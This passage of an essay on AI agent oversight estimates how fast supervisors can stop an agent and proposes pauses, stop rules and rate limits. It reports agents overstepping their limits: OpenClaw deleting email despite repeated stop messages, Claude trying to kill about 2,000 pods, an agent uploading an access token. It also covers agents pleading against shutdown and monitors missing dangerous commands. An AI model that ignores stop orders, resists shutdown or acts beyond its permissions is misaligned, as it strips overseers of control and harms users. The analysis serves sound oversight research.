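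Anyone who needs a figure for a particular system therefore has to assemble it from separate sources. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1980s in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task. Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* describes a method in which an analyst estimates how long an operator needs to recognise a problem, diagnose it and respond. The analyst adjusts these times for the operator's experience, stress and controls, then uses a curve to find the probability that the operator will not respond in time. The laboratory adds that nobody has satisfactorily shown that such methods predict accurately.

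A similar calculation for an AI agent needs two formulas:

**delay when the person acts = notice + understand + (m × decide) + s + act + halt**

**mean delay = (1 − p) × delay when the person acts + p × automatic limit**

Here m is a multiplier for moral conflict, s is the number of seconds a plea adds, and p is the share of people who never act. Without conflict, m is 1 and s is 0. The automatic limit is the time at which the software ends the run by itself. Without this limit, the mean is undefined, because a person who never acts has no stopping time.

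### Choosing the baseline

The best baseline comes from timing an organisation's own staff at their own screens. To turn such times into an estimate, analysts following guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, collect a range of times from records, simulators and interviews, and ask how long the slowest crews would take. They also check for omitted steps, such as fetching a tool, and allow for conditions such as fatigue or an unfamiliar situation.

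Analysts then check their own judgement for biases, which tend to make estimates too low. People think of the situations they have practised and underestimate how long complicated ones take. They also underestimate the effect of interruptions, which can lengthen a task by 30% to 100%, not counting the interruption itself.

An estimate may also need a stage for coordination between teams. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* divides a human action into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. If a supervisor has to phone the IT department to stop an agent, the estimate needs a separate term for that call.

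Suppose an agent is rescheduling hospital appointments when an alarm alerts the supervisor that some of the agent's changes are wrong. Stopping the agent would leave other patients without appointments. Assume that without emotional conflict she would take 3 seconds to notice the alarm, 8 to understand it, 4 to decide and 1.5 to act. The agent would halt 0.5 seconds later, for a total of 17 seconds.

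All five figures are assumptions, but published times make some of them plausible. The FAA's old estimate for avoiding another aircraft also allowed 4 seconds for the decision. For the action, Idaho National Laboratory's standard times for using a computer are 0.4 seconds to move a hand to the mouse, 1.1 to point at a target and 0.2 to press a button, or 1.7 in total. The half-second halt assumes the stop control works, which tests of agent software give reason to doubt.

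The total is close to the time trained reactor crews took in simulators. When the automatic shutdown failed, they shut the reactor down by hand in about 16 seconds, and typical times ranged from 12 to 23 seconds across different tests.

The 8 seconds for understanding is the weakest assumption, because an emergency shutdown is a simple response to a clear signal. Crews who had to isolate a ruptured steam generator took about 500 seconds, and typical times ranged from 220 to 1,021 seconds. If the hospital supervisor has to open patients' records to see which changes are wrong, she could need minutes, and conflict would account for only a small part of the delay.

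### Multiplying decision time or adding seconds

In the drift diffusion model, moral conflict lowers the drift rate, so it should lengthen a slow decision more than a quick one. This is a reason to multiply the decision time by a factor for conflict rather than add a fixed delay.

In the dilemma experiments, conflicted stories took 1.02 to 2.02 times as long on average as the comparison stories, which is consistent with a multiplier of 1 to 2. With that multiplier, the hospital supervisor's decision takes 4 to 8 seconds, and the total is 17 to 21 seconds.

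Adding seconds gives almost the same result here. Adding the zero to 3.5 seconds from the dilemma experiments would make the total 17 to 20.5 seconds. The choice between adding and multiplying matters more for what Gaube and colleagues call deliberative oversight, such as reviewing medical or judicial decisions. A decision that takes 30 seconds without conflict could take up to 33.5 seconds by addition or 60 by multiplication. Nobody seems to have tested which is right for supervisors, so an estimate for a slow decision should show both.

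Within the range, the multiplier should be higher when the options are more evenly matched. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) analysed 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States who used Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare. People took longer over dilemmas where the paper's model predicted their choice with less certainty. An organisation could describe its cases to staff in advance and ask what they would do. If nearly everyone would stop the agent, a multiplier near 1 is reasonable, and if they split evenly, it should be closer to 2.

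The true multiplier could be higher than 2. In *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, participants took 6.6 seconds to approve of doing harm in a dilemma and 2.9 seconds to reject it, a ratio of 2.3. For allowing harm, the times were 4.4 and 3.3 seconds, a ratio of 1.3. These ratios are only a rough check on the multiplier because they compare approving with rejecting, rather than a conflicted dilemma with an easy one.

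The agent may also beg the supervisor to leave it running. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, a plea added 1.1 seconds when the robot had been sociable and 10.1 seconds when it had been machine-like. The estimate adds this delay to the others because a surprising message takes the supervisor extra time to understand, whatever else she is considering.

| Stage | Assumed baseline | With moral conflict | With moral conflict and a plea |
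|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Understand | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Decide | 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 5.1 to 18.1 s |
| Act | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Halt | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total delay** | **17 s** | **17 to 21 s** | **18.1 to 31.1 s** |

Multiplying would change the estimate more for the plea than it did for moral conflict. After a plea, people took 1.2 times as long to switch off the sociable robot and 3.4 times as long to switch off the machine-like one. Applying those ratios to a decision of 4 to 8 seconds gives a total of about 18 to 40 seconds.

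The estimate needs no separate multiplier for doubt about whether the alarm is real, because the time for understanding already includes the time the supervisor spends checking the records.

### People who never act

These totals apply only to supervisors who eventually stop the agent. Suppose that 30% never do, and that an automatic limit ends the run after 300 seconds. At the upper end of the range, the mean delay is:

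**(0.7 × 31.1) + (0.3 × 300) = about 112 seconds**

The people who never act contribute 90 of the mean's 112 seconds, because each of them adds almost ten times as much to it as an average supervisor who acts. At the lower end of the range the mean is still about 103 seconds, so uncertainty about both conflicts changes it by only 9 seconds. Each additional percentage point of non-response adds about 2.7 seconds.

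| Share who never act | Mean delay, 60-second limit | Mean delay, 300-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 s | 31 s |
| 2.4% | 32 s | 38 s |
| 10% | 34 s | 58 s |
| 30% | 40 s | 112 s |

The mean also depends heavily on the automatic limit. Shortening the limit from 300 seconds to 60 reduces the mean from 112 seconds to 40, although the supervisors behave exactly as before. A delay of 112 seconds is also not typical, since supervisors who act take about 31 seconds on average and the rest wait for the limit.

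The 30% is a stress case, set deliberately high to show how badly the arrangement could fail. It is the share of people who left the robot on when it objected, and because that group had only 43 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. A hospital supervisor should be more likely to stop the system because, unlike these participants, she has a duty to act and a reason to hurry. The 2.4% in the table is the share who left a silent robot on.

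30% is not a maximum either, since pilots usually continue unstable landing approaches they should break off. Supervisors may also fail to act because they are away from their desks or lack permission. A forecast would require counting how often the hospital's own supervisors fail to stop the agent in realistic drills.

### The share who act too late

Even among people who act, the average response time hides the slow responses. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) argue in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that a single figure for the time a nuclear crew needs can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. The alternative is to estimate the whole distribution of times and calculate how often the time needed exceeds the time available.

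Chang (2024) reports in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* that a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times, generally fits reactor crews' times best. For some actions, the slowest 5% of times were at least six times the median. Idaho National Laboratory's figures for alarm responses suggest that a ratio of about three is more typical.

Suppose hospital supervisors' times also have this shape and a ratio of three. If those who act take 31.1 seconds on average, the median is about 25 seconds, but one in 20 takes more than 75. The next table shows how many would fail to stop the agent within 60 seconds, a deadline chosen only for illustration.

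| Average among those who act | Share of those who act later than 60 s | Share who never act | Total who miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.1 s | 2% | 2.4% | 4% |
| 31.1 s | 9% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 18.1 s | 2% | 30% | 31% |
| 31.1 s | 9% | 30% | 37% |

Under the NRC's guidance, reactor crews following written procedures have enough time if the time available is at least twice the average time needed. That rule may be too lenient for an AI agent. In the example, 60 seconds is almost twice the upper average, yet 9% of those who act are late. According to the guidance, a factor of two may leave little or no real margin when an action is short.

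Supervisors can act in time and still do the wrong thing. They may overlook the real fault, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* overlooked silent defects. The NRC estimates the probability of making a mistake separately from that of running out of time, then adds the two. The table covers only the probability of running out of time.

### Likely errors in the estimate

Adding the delays from moral conflict and the plea probably makes the estimate slightly too high, because the supervisor can think about her patients while she takes in the plea, and the sum counts that time twice. If the delays overlapped completely, only the longer one would count, and the upper total would fall from 31.1 seconds to 27.1. Nuclear analysts have a similar problem. According to the NRC, the industry's research institute, EPRI, avoided double counting by using the larger of two error probabilities when an action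 had little time to spare.

However, two difficulties can do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Xing and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots read aircraft dials under different lighting and acceleration. Dimming the light alone raised the error rate from 7% to 20%, and increasing the acceleration alone left it at 7%. Doing both raised it to 45%.

Those are error rates, but the single-boundary version of the drift diffusion model predicts something similar for delays. Suppose the boundary is 1.5 and each conflict lowers the drift rate by 0.6 from a starting value of 1.5. One conflict then adds 0.7 seconds, but two together add 4 seconds. Delays might combine this way if the agent's plea mentions patients who will lose their appointments, because the plea then strengthens the moral reason for leaving the agent running.

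The estimate is probably also too high because it uses students to represent trained operators. Practice made drivers faster, and an operator who has rehearsed stopping a system should have less to work out. Most students in the robot experiment were also studying technical subjects, and technology enthusiasts hesitated longer after the plea. This correction does not apply to the many people who supervise agents without special training.

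Other differences between groups could raise or lower the estimate. *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* tested German students, who had up to 2.5 seconds to make choices in virtual reality, and warns that people of other ages and backgrounds might react differently. Chang reports that even within the nuclear industry, early comparisons of simulator data with other sources, such as maintenance records, found discrepancies in human reliability too large to neglect.

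The estimate is probably too low because dilemma experiments lack real stakes. If real stakes doubled the evidence the supervisor wanted before deciding, her 8-second decision could take 32 seconds under the model, and the total with the plea would be about 55 seconds.

Real stakes can also make people hurry, so the 10.1 seconds estimated for the plea may be too long. But urgency can remove at most 10.1 seconds from the plea, while extra caution could add 24 seconds to the decision. When the harms on each side are close to equal, the estimate is more likely to be too low.

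Nuclear records lack the data to answer this question. Xing and colleagues list reluctance to carry out a plan because of its possible negative effects as an influence on performance. They found that current nuclear performance databases contain no data on this or other forms of stress, because operators generally train under normal stress.

The estimate is also too low because the times recorded in dilemma studies leave out any deciding that people do while they read the story, and the hospital estimate's 8 seconds for understanding may not cover it.

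The times include reading the final question, which makes the multiplier look smaller than it is. The ratio of 2 comes from Cummins and Cummins's comparison with easy refusals. If their students spent 2 seconds reading the question in each case, the decisions themselves took 4.96 and 1.45 seconds, a ratio of 3.4.

Researchers could measure reading time separately. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* timed 40 people reading dilemmas in a pilot study to set time limits for later experiments. Until someone does this for both conflicted and easy dilemmas, the 2 seconds is a guess. A multiplier of 3.4 would raise the upper end of the hospital estimate from about 31 seconds to 37.

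## Comparing the delay with the speed of AI agents

A delay of half a minute can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how much the AI agent does in that time. For an agent that works at a steady pace, the calculation is short:

**effects before the halt = action rate × total delay**

Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent makes 5 changes a second. Like the times in the hospital estimate, this rate is an assumption.

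| Case | Total delay | Changes before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| No emotional conflict | 17 s | 85 |
| Moral conflict and a plea, upper end | 31.1 s | about 156 |
| Mean, if 30% never act and the run ends after 300 s | 112 s | about 560 |

Moral conflict and the plea account for about 70 of the 156 changes in the second row. The 560 in the last row combines the roughly 156 changes made on average if the supervisor acts with the 1,500 made if nobody does. A hospital that prepared to repair 560 changes would usually have far too many staff ready, and sometimes far too few.

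If the agent was making wrong changes for 20 seconds before the alarm sounded, the hospital has another 100 to repair. That is more than the agent makes during the whole 17-second delay, so earlier detection can prevent more wrong changes than a faster decision.

### Several agents and unequal harms

Four agents like the hospital's would make 340 changes in 17 seconds if one control stopped them all at once. If the supervisor had to stop them separately and each further stop took 5 seconds, the last agent would run for 32 seconds and the total would rise to 490. With ten agents, the total would be 850 changes with a shared control and 1,975 with separate controls. The number of extra changes made under separate controls grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

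Actions also differ in how much harm they do, which the calculation can include:

**expected harm = total delay × (rate₁ × harm₁ + rate₂ × harm₂ + …)**

Suppose one in 50 of the hospital agent's changes cancels an operation, which takes three hours to rearrange, and the rest take a clerk one minute each to reverse. At 5 changes a second, each second of delay adds about 23 minutes of work, almost four-fifths of it from the cancellations. A delay of 17 seconds adds 6.5 hours of work, and one of 31.1 seconds adds almost 12. Preventing the agent from cancelling operations would save more work than halving the supervisor's delay.

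### Agents that click and agents that run scripts

Agents that use a computer as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking, are fairly slow. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) timed such agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with medium reasoning averaged 268 seconds and 32.5 steps per task, or about 8 seconds a step. With less reasoning, it took almost 9 seconds a step and needed far more steps because it kept repeating failed actions.

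OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished tasks in 89.5 seconds on average by sending its actions in batches, about one every 15 seconds. The actions in a batch run one after another before the model gets a new view of the screen. A supervisor who sees nothing happen for 10 seconds may therefore be about to see several actions in quick succession.

Part of the slowness comes from the software around the model. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on desktop tasks, an average of 6.5 seconds passes between when an agent looks at the screen and when it acts. On Android phones, the gap ranges from about 4 to 15 seconds. The official OSWorld scripts also make agents wait 0 to 10 seconds after each action.

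These agents may not stay this slow. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) built a controller that cut the median time from observation to action by 85.5% compared with an existing agent. If the same cut applied to Gemini's 8.2-second steps, Gemini could take 14 steps instead of two in 17 seconds. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) reports that a phone agent with 7 billion parameters needed about 0.2 seconds of model time per step. That figure excludes the time to read the screen and carry out the action, so the agent would be slower in use.

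Faster equipment does not always make an agent faster, though. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time between an action and the next screenshot from 2–3 seconds to 28 milliseconds or less, GPT-6 Astra took about 10 seconds longer per task. Screenshots now arrived before windows had opened, so the model had to take another.

| Agent | Pace | In 17 s | In 31.1 s | In 112 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
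| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | one batch per 15 s | 1 batch | 2 batches | 7 batches |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium reasoning | one step per 8.2 s | 2 steps | 4 steps | 14 steps |
| Phone agent, model time only | one step per 0.2 s | about 80 steps | about 150 steps | about 540 steps |
| Hospital agent (assumed) | 5 changes per s | 85 changes | 156 changes | 560 changes |

Agents that run scripts are harder to time, because a count of their actions can badly understate their effects. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in *SWE-chat* in which software developers worked with coding agents. The agents made about 2 million tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or use another program. More than 45% of these were commands run in a shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. Each command counts as one tool call whether it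 lists a folder or deletes ten thousand files.

The developers sent about 229,000 prompts, so the agents made an average of nearly nine tool calls per prompt. In Claude Code, the median turn, which lasts from a prompt until the agent stops working, took about 20 seconds. The time between tool calls is probably longer than the two or three seconds you get by dividing that duration by the average number of calls, because a few very long turns raise the average but hardly affect the median duration.

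Once a script is running, its speed depends on the computer and the services it contacts, not on the model's thinking time. A rate of 5 changes a second is modest for a program that updates records one after another. An organisation can measure the real rate by using its logs to count changed records, sent messages or deleted files instead of tool calls.

Agents also work in parallel. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, which is another agent that it starts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He also started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to review.

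The supervisor's decision time hardly matters when an agent runs overnight. If the agent went wrong soon after 10 p.m., it could be nearly seven hours before anyone noticed. Even a slow screen-clicking agent could take about 3,000 steps in that time. The Nuro agent's output was fairly safe to leave overnight because the engineer still had to review the proposed changes.

### When one action is enough

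Multiplying a rate by a delay gives a useful estimate of harm when the harm builds up gradually, but not when one action causes most of it. The supervisor then has to intervene before that action, however slowly the agent works. Chen and Wang similarly note that when an agent aims at a moving target, a better decision cannot repair an action the agent has already committed to.

One command can also affect many systems at once. Anthropic reports that Claude, during a long session inside the company, tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs using hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, a person watching the screen would have seen just a few actions cause a very large effect.

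Other actions are small, but stopping the agent afterwards does not undo them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token, a kind of password for software, to an internal computing cluster. The engineer has to cancel the token and check whether anyone has used it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 0.8% of almost a million sampled tool calls by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share of the hospital agent's changes were irreversible, it would make one every 25 seconds on average.

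| Delay | Chance of at least one irreversible action at 5 actions a second | Same chance at one action every 8.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 17 s | 49% | 2% |
| 31.1 s | 71% | 3% |

These chances assume that irreversible actions are spread evenly, which is doubtful. An agent that is deleting files by mistake may do nothing else until someone stops it. The 0.8% is also based on Claude's classifications, and nearly half the tool calls in the sample came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version. A hospital agent that texts patients about every change would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

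### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue was the Meta alignment director who watched an agent mass-delete her email. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the software, OpenClaw, as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for prompts. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the exchange.

Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to stay within the model's text limit. Compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait, and the agent began running commands to delete her email.

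At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. She then ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent, in her words "like I was defusing a bomb". According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that she could not stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine.

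Her messages roughly show how much of the delay she spent deciding to stop the agent and how much she spent on messages that failed. Her question at 6:00 suggests that she was still working out what was happening, and by 6:01 she had clearly decided that the agent should stop. The screenshot shows only minutes, so understanding and deciding together took between a few seconds and almost two minutes after her question. She then spent at least one more minute, and perhaps three, on the failed messages before she began to run. Nobody has published when she first noticed the deletions or when the process ended.

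The next release of OpenClaw is good evidence that the stop channel was at fault. The notes for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, list new phrases that stop the agent when a user sends them alone (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of them, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", match messages Yue sent, so the earlier version probably treated both as ordinary conversation. A stop phrase still had to be sent alone, so "Stop don't do anything" might have failed even after the update.

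An ordinary message can stop an agent only if the agent reads it in time and acts on it. Chen and Wang found that agents often act on old information even after newer information has arrived, because they cannot use the newer information until their next decision. Likewise, an agent that reads messages only between commands would finish its current command before reading a new message. If that command deletes items in a loop, the agent might delete all of them first.

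The size of the loss is less certain than the sequence of events. Dataconomy and the collection by Wang and colleagues both report over 200 deleted emails, and the collection describes the deletion as irreversible. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails. A note in one of the agent's commands mentions moving messages to the trash, where users can usually recover them for a while.

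Even so, by a rough calculation, the failure of the 6:01 message mattered more than hesitation would have. If the agent deleted 200 emails at a steady rate over the four minutes from 6:00, a working message at 6:01 would have saved about 150 of them. An extra 14 seconds of hesitation, the most that moral conflict and a plea add in the hospital estimate, would have let the agent delete about 12 more.

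Yue's case is weak evidence about emotional conflict. She was alarmed, but alarm gave her another reason to stop the agent, and nothing in her account suggests she wanted to spare it. The agent expressed regret only afterwards, when it admitted breaking her instruction and promised not to do so again. Such a promise offers little protection if the software can remove it from the conversation, as it removed the instruction.

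### How often people approve and interrupt

People interrupt coding agents often enough for researchers to study it, but most interruptions have little to do with emergencies. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. New users automatically approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

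Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The reasons for interrupting fit either explanation:

| Reason for interrupting Claude Code | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
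| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The list covers only the most common reasons for interrupting. Preventing harm is not among them, though some corrections may have prevented it. None of these people seems to have faced a moral conflict or a plea. Their interruptions show that the stop control is easy to use in an ordinary coding session, but are poor evidence of what someone would do in the hospital.

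Baumann and colleagues found a similar rate of interruption, 4.5% of turns, in data running to September 2026. Users objected roughly ten times as often once the agent had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts. Objecting at the end works well for code that nobody has used yet, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

When developers interrupted, they often chose a good moment. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning and starts the work, although that call made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. At that point the developer has a plan to read and the agent has changed little or nothing. This fits the finding that users reject plans far more often than single actions.

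The length of an agent's turns shows how little time a supervisor has to intervene. The median turn in the data from Baumann and colleagues lasted 20 seconds. If a supervisor needs 17 seconds to act on a warning, the warning is useful only in the first three seconds of such a turn. In Anthropic's data the median turn lasted 45 seconds, so a warning would be useful in the first 28 seconds, or the first 14 if conflict and a plea raise the supervisor's delay to 31.1 seconds. Neither study measured how long people took to interrupt after something went wrong, and the share of turns without an interruption is not a failure rate, since most turns needed none.

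Longer turns give people more time to intervene, but people may also stop watching. In both studies, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Few people are likely to watch a screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

Agents sometimes stop to ask for clarification, which could make up for lapses in human attention, but the two studies differ on how often this happens. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with agents asking questions in only about 3% of turns. The developers in their study had volunteered to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording tool. Anthropic's data cover many more users, but Anthropic sells the agent it studied.

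A slow answer to an approval request does no harm, but many people avoid the requests. In figures Anthropic published in August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them altogether, and 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off requests for shell commands. The approval rate Anthropic gave was 93% earlier and 97% more recently.

People still need a working stop control, even with the automated check that replaced many of these requests. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. That figure is uncertain because the sample is small, but some dangerous commands will get through, and a person will have to stop what follows.

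### When a live stop can work

A live stop takes time even if the supervisor decides instantly. In the hospital estimate, noticing, understanding, acting and halting take 13 seconds, during which the agent makes 65 changes. If serious harm occurs sooner than that, a live stop cannot prevent it.

| Time from the warning to serious harm | What the hospital supervisor can do |
|---|---|
| Under 13 s | Too late, even with an instant decision |
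| 13 to 17 s | In time only if she decides faster than the estimate assumes |
| 17 to 31 s | In time without emotional conflict, possibly too late with it |
| 31 to 75 s | Usually in time, though slower supervisors fail |
| Over 75 s | Almost always in time, if she acts at all |

Emotional conflict makes the most difference in the third row. The boundaries come from averages, so real supervisors would fall on both sides of each one. The 75-second figure is the time that one in 20 supervisors at the upper end of the estimate would exceed.

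The hospital can use the same reasoning to set a safe speed for the agent. Suppose it can repair 50 wrong changes without harm to patients. At 5 changes a second, the agent makes 50 changes in 10 seconds, before the supervisor has understood the alarm. If the supervisor takes 75 seconds to respond, the agent could safely make no more than one change every 1.5 seconds, which a rate limit could enforce. A screen-clicking agent that takes 8.2 seconds a step would need almost seven minutes to make 50 changes, if each step made only one change.

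A live stop therefore works best when an agent makes small, reversible changes at a known rate while somebody is watching. The stop must also reach the running process, which Yue's messages failed to do, and halt any subagents and scripts the agent has started. Under those conditions, reducing emotional conflict could prevent damage.

Interruption comes too late to prevent harm when the first harmful action is irreversible, when the warning arrives only after the damage, or when nobody sees the warning for hours. Requiring a person's approval before the action can still prevent the harm in these cases, but only if that person reads the request.

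## Designing oversight around slow human decisions

An organisation can usually gain more by setting in advance what the agent does while a person is deciding than by training that person to decide faster. Such training would not shorten the other stages of the hospital supervisor's delay, and it would not help if she never acted.

### What happens if nobody acts

Most agents carry on unless someone stops them. An organisation can reverse this with a timer that pauses the agent after a warning unless a person tells it to continue within, say, 20 seconds. This makes slow noticing, understanding and deciding much less harmful, though it doesn't make anyone faster. At 5 changes a second, with half a second to halt, the hospital agent would make about 100 changes after the warning if nobody responded. Without the timer, it would make 1,500 before reaching the 300-second limit.

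The support for a timer comes more from arithmetic than from experiments. In the hospital's stress case, people who never acted accounted for most of the mean delay, and a 20-second timer would remove nearly all of their share. Chemical plants offer a precedent. Perez describes a common arrangement in which a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. A default pause also helps when supervisors freeze because both options look bad, since the agent stops if they do nothing.

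The timer starts only after a warning, and an agent running overnight may go wrong without triggering one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving agents a limited lifespan, so that they shut down by themselves if they lose contact with whatever started them. A stricter version would require a person to renew the agent's permission every hour. An agent that went wrong just after 10 p.m. could then do damage for one hour instead of seven. But an agent that is working properly would also stop while everyone is asleep.

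A default pause fails if people press "continue" without reading the warning, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with permission requests. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that people review requests less well when the requests are too frequent or rushed. A countdown rushes people by design, so it needs a monitor with few false alarms. The pause can also fail in the software. Khan found that when an agent framework pauses one branch of a task for approval, parallel branches can keep acting, so a rejection comes too late to prevent those actions.

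For some tasks, stopping everything would be the worse default. The hospital agent is still arranging urgent transfers correctly while it wrongly cancels routine appointments. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which take away permissions or tools. A soft stop could block cancellations and leave transfers running. The supervisor would not have to choose between two groups of patients, so this would remove her moral conflict rather than rush her decision. It works only if the hospital separated the two permissions beforehand and the fault affects only cancellations. If the agent is working from corrupted patient data, the transfers may be wrong too.

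### Pausing before terminating

To terminate an agent with a clear conscience, a supervisor has to judge whether the fault is real, how serious it is and who will suffer from the stop. If she can pause the agent instead, she can postpone most of these judgements and decide later whether to resume the task, hand it to staff or end it. This should mainly shorten decision time, although nobody seems to have compared how quickly supervisors act when they can pause with how quickly they act when they can only terminate.

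The benefit of checking after the pause is easier to calculate. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is an even chance that the alarm is real, and a check takes 30 seconds. Each second the system runs with a fault adds about 23 minutes of repair work.

| Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Check, then pause | 0.5 × 30 × 23 = 345 minutes of repair work |
| Pause, then check | 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes, if a needless pause costs 10 minutes |

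She would have to be almost certain that the alarm was false before checking first became the better choice.

Pausing an agent can leave its task half finished, however. If the agent has cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. A payment may have left one account without reaching another. Meanwhile, new requests for urgent transfers keep arriving, so a pause that is harmless for a minute may be dangerous after an hour. Khan found that some frameworks, when resumed, restart from a point before an action that has already taken effect, and so carry it out twice. This could hurt a patient if the action is a drug order, though a duplicate text message would only be annoying.

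Stopping the agent gradually is one way to reduce the harm. Perez describes the "glide stop" on Washington's escalators, which brings the steps to rest gradually within 60 inches so that riders keep their footing. The hospital agent could similarly finish the appointment it is moving, start no others, and lose its access after two seconds even if it hasn't finished. At 5 changes a second, it could make at most 10 more changes in that time.

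The pause also needs a deadline and a person responsible for it. Herrmann wants interventions to end automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody has to remember to switch the system back. That suits a self-parking car, but after a safety warning it would restart the agent before anyone understood what had gone wrong. When the hospital's deadline passes, the agent should stay paused while the system calls a second person and staff start arranging transfers by phone.

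### Agreeing on stop rules beforehand

International aviation rules now settle the conflict that the Tupolev's crew faced at Überlingen. Pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller contradicts it, and once they report the advisory, the controller stops giving them instructions that would change their path. The second rule matters as much as the first because it ends the conflicting instructions.

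A rule for the hospital might read: "If the monitor flags more than three wrong cancellations in 100 changes, whoever is at the desk pauses cancellations. A colleague who disagrees can explain why after the pause." Such a rule shortens the decision and perhaps the time needed to understand the alarm, since the supervisor only has to recognise one pattern, not diagnose the fault. In the hospital estimate, conflict adds at most 14 seconds to her decision, so a rule could save about 14 seconds at most by removing the conflict.

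Evidence that people follow such rules is mixed at best. Pilots often seem not to follow TCAS advisories, and they rarely break off unstable landing approaches. Perez notes that aviation has responded to the landing problem with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Boston had a better result after the man's death on the escalator at Davis station, when the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in the earlier case. This is only one case, and the earlier death had been in the news, so the campaign may not explain the faster response.

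The trigger should be something the supervisor can see, and it often has to be a pattern, because an agent can drift into harm through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. How much time that gives a supervisor depends on the agent's speed: 30 seconds at 8.2 seconds a step, which is enough to act on, but less than a second at 5 actions a second.

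Rules should also specify who may stop the agent. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. Pausing an agent does less damage than shutting down a refinery, so a hospital could let anyone at the desk order a pause. Termination needs tighter control. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

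Simple rules miss cases that their writers did not foresee. An agent that gets 2% of its changes wrong would never trigger the hospital's rule, yet at 5 changes a second it would make 360 wrong changes an hour. The hospital would need a second limit on the total number of wrong changes. But if it keeps adding rules, some will eventually conflict, and the supervisor will again have to choose between instructions.

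### Limiting risky actions and delaying irreversible ones

A rate limit leaves every stage of the delay as long as before and reduces what the agent can do in the meantime. The limit follows from two numbers:

**maximum rate = L ÷ T**

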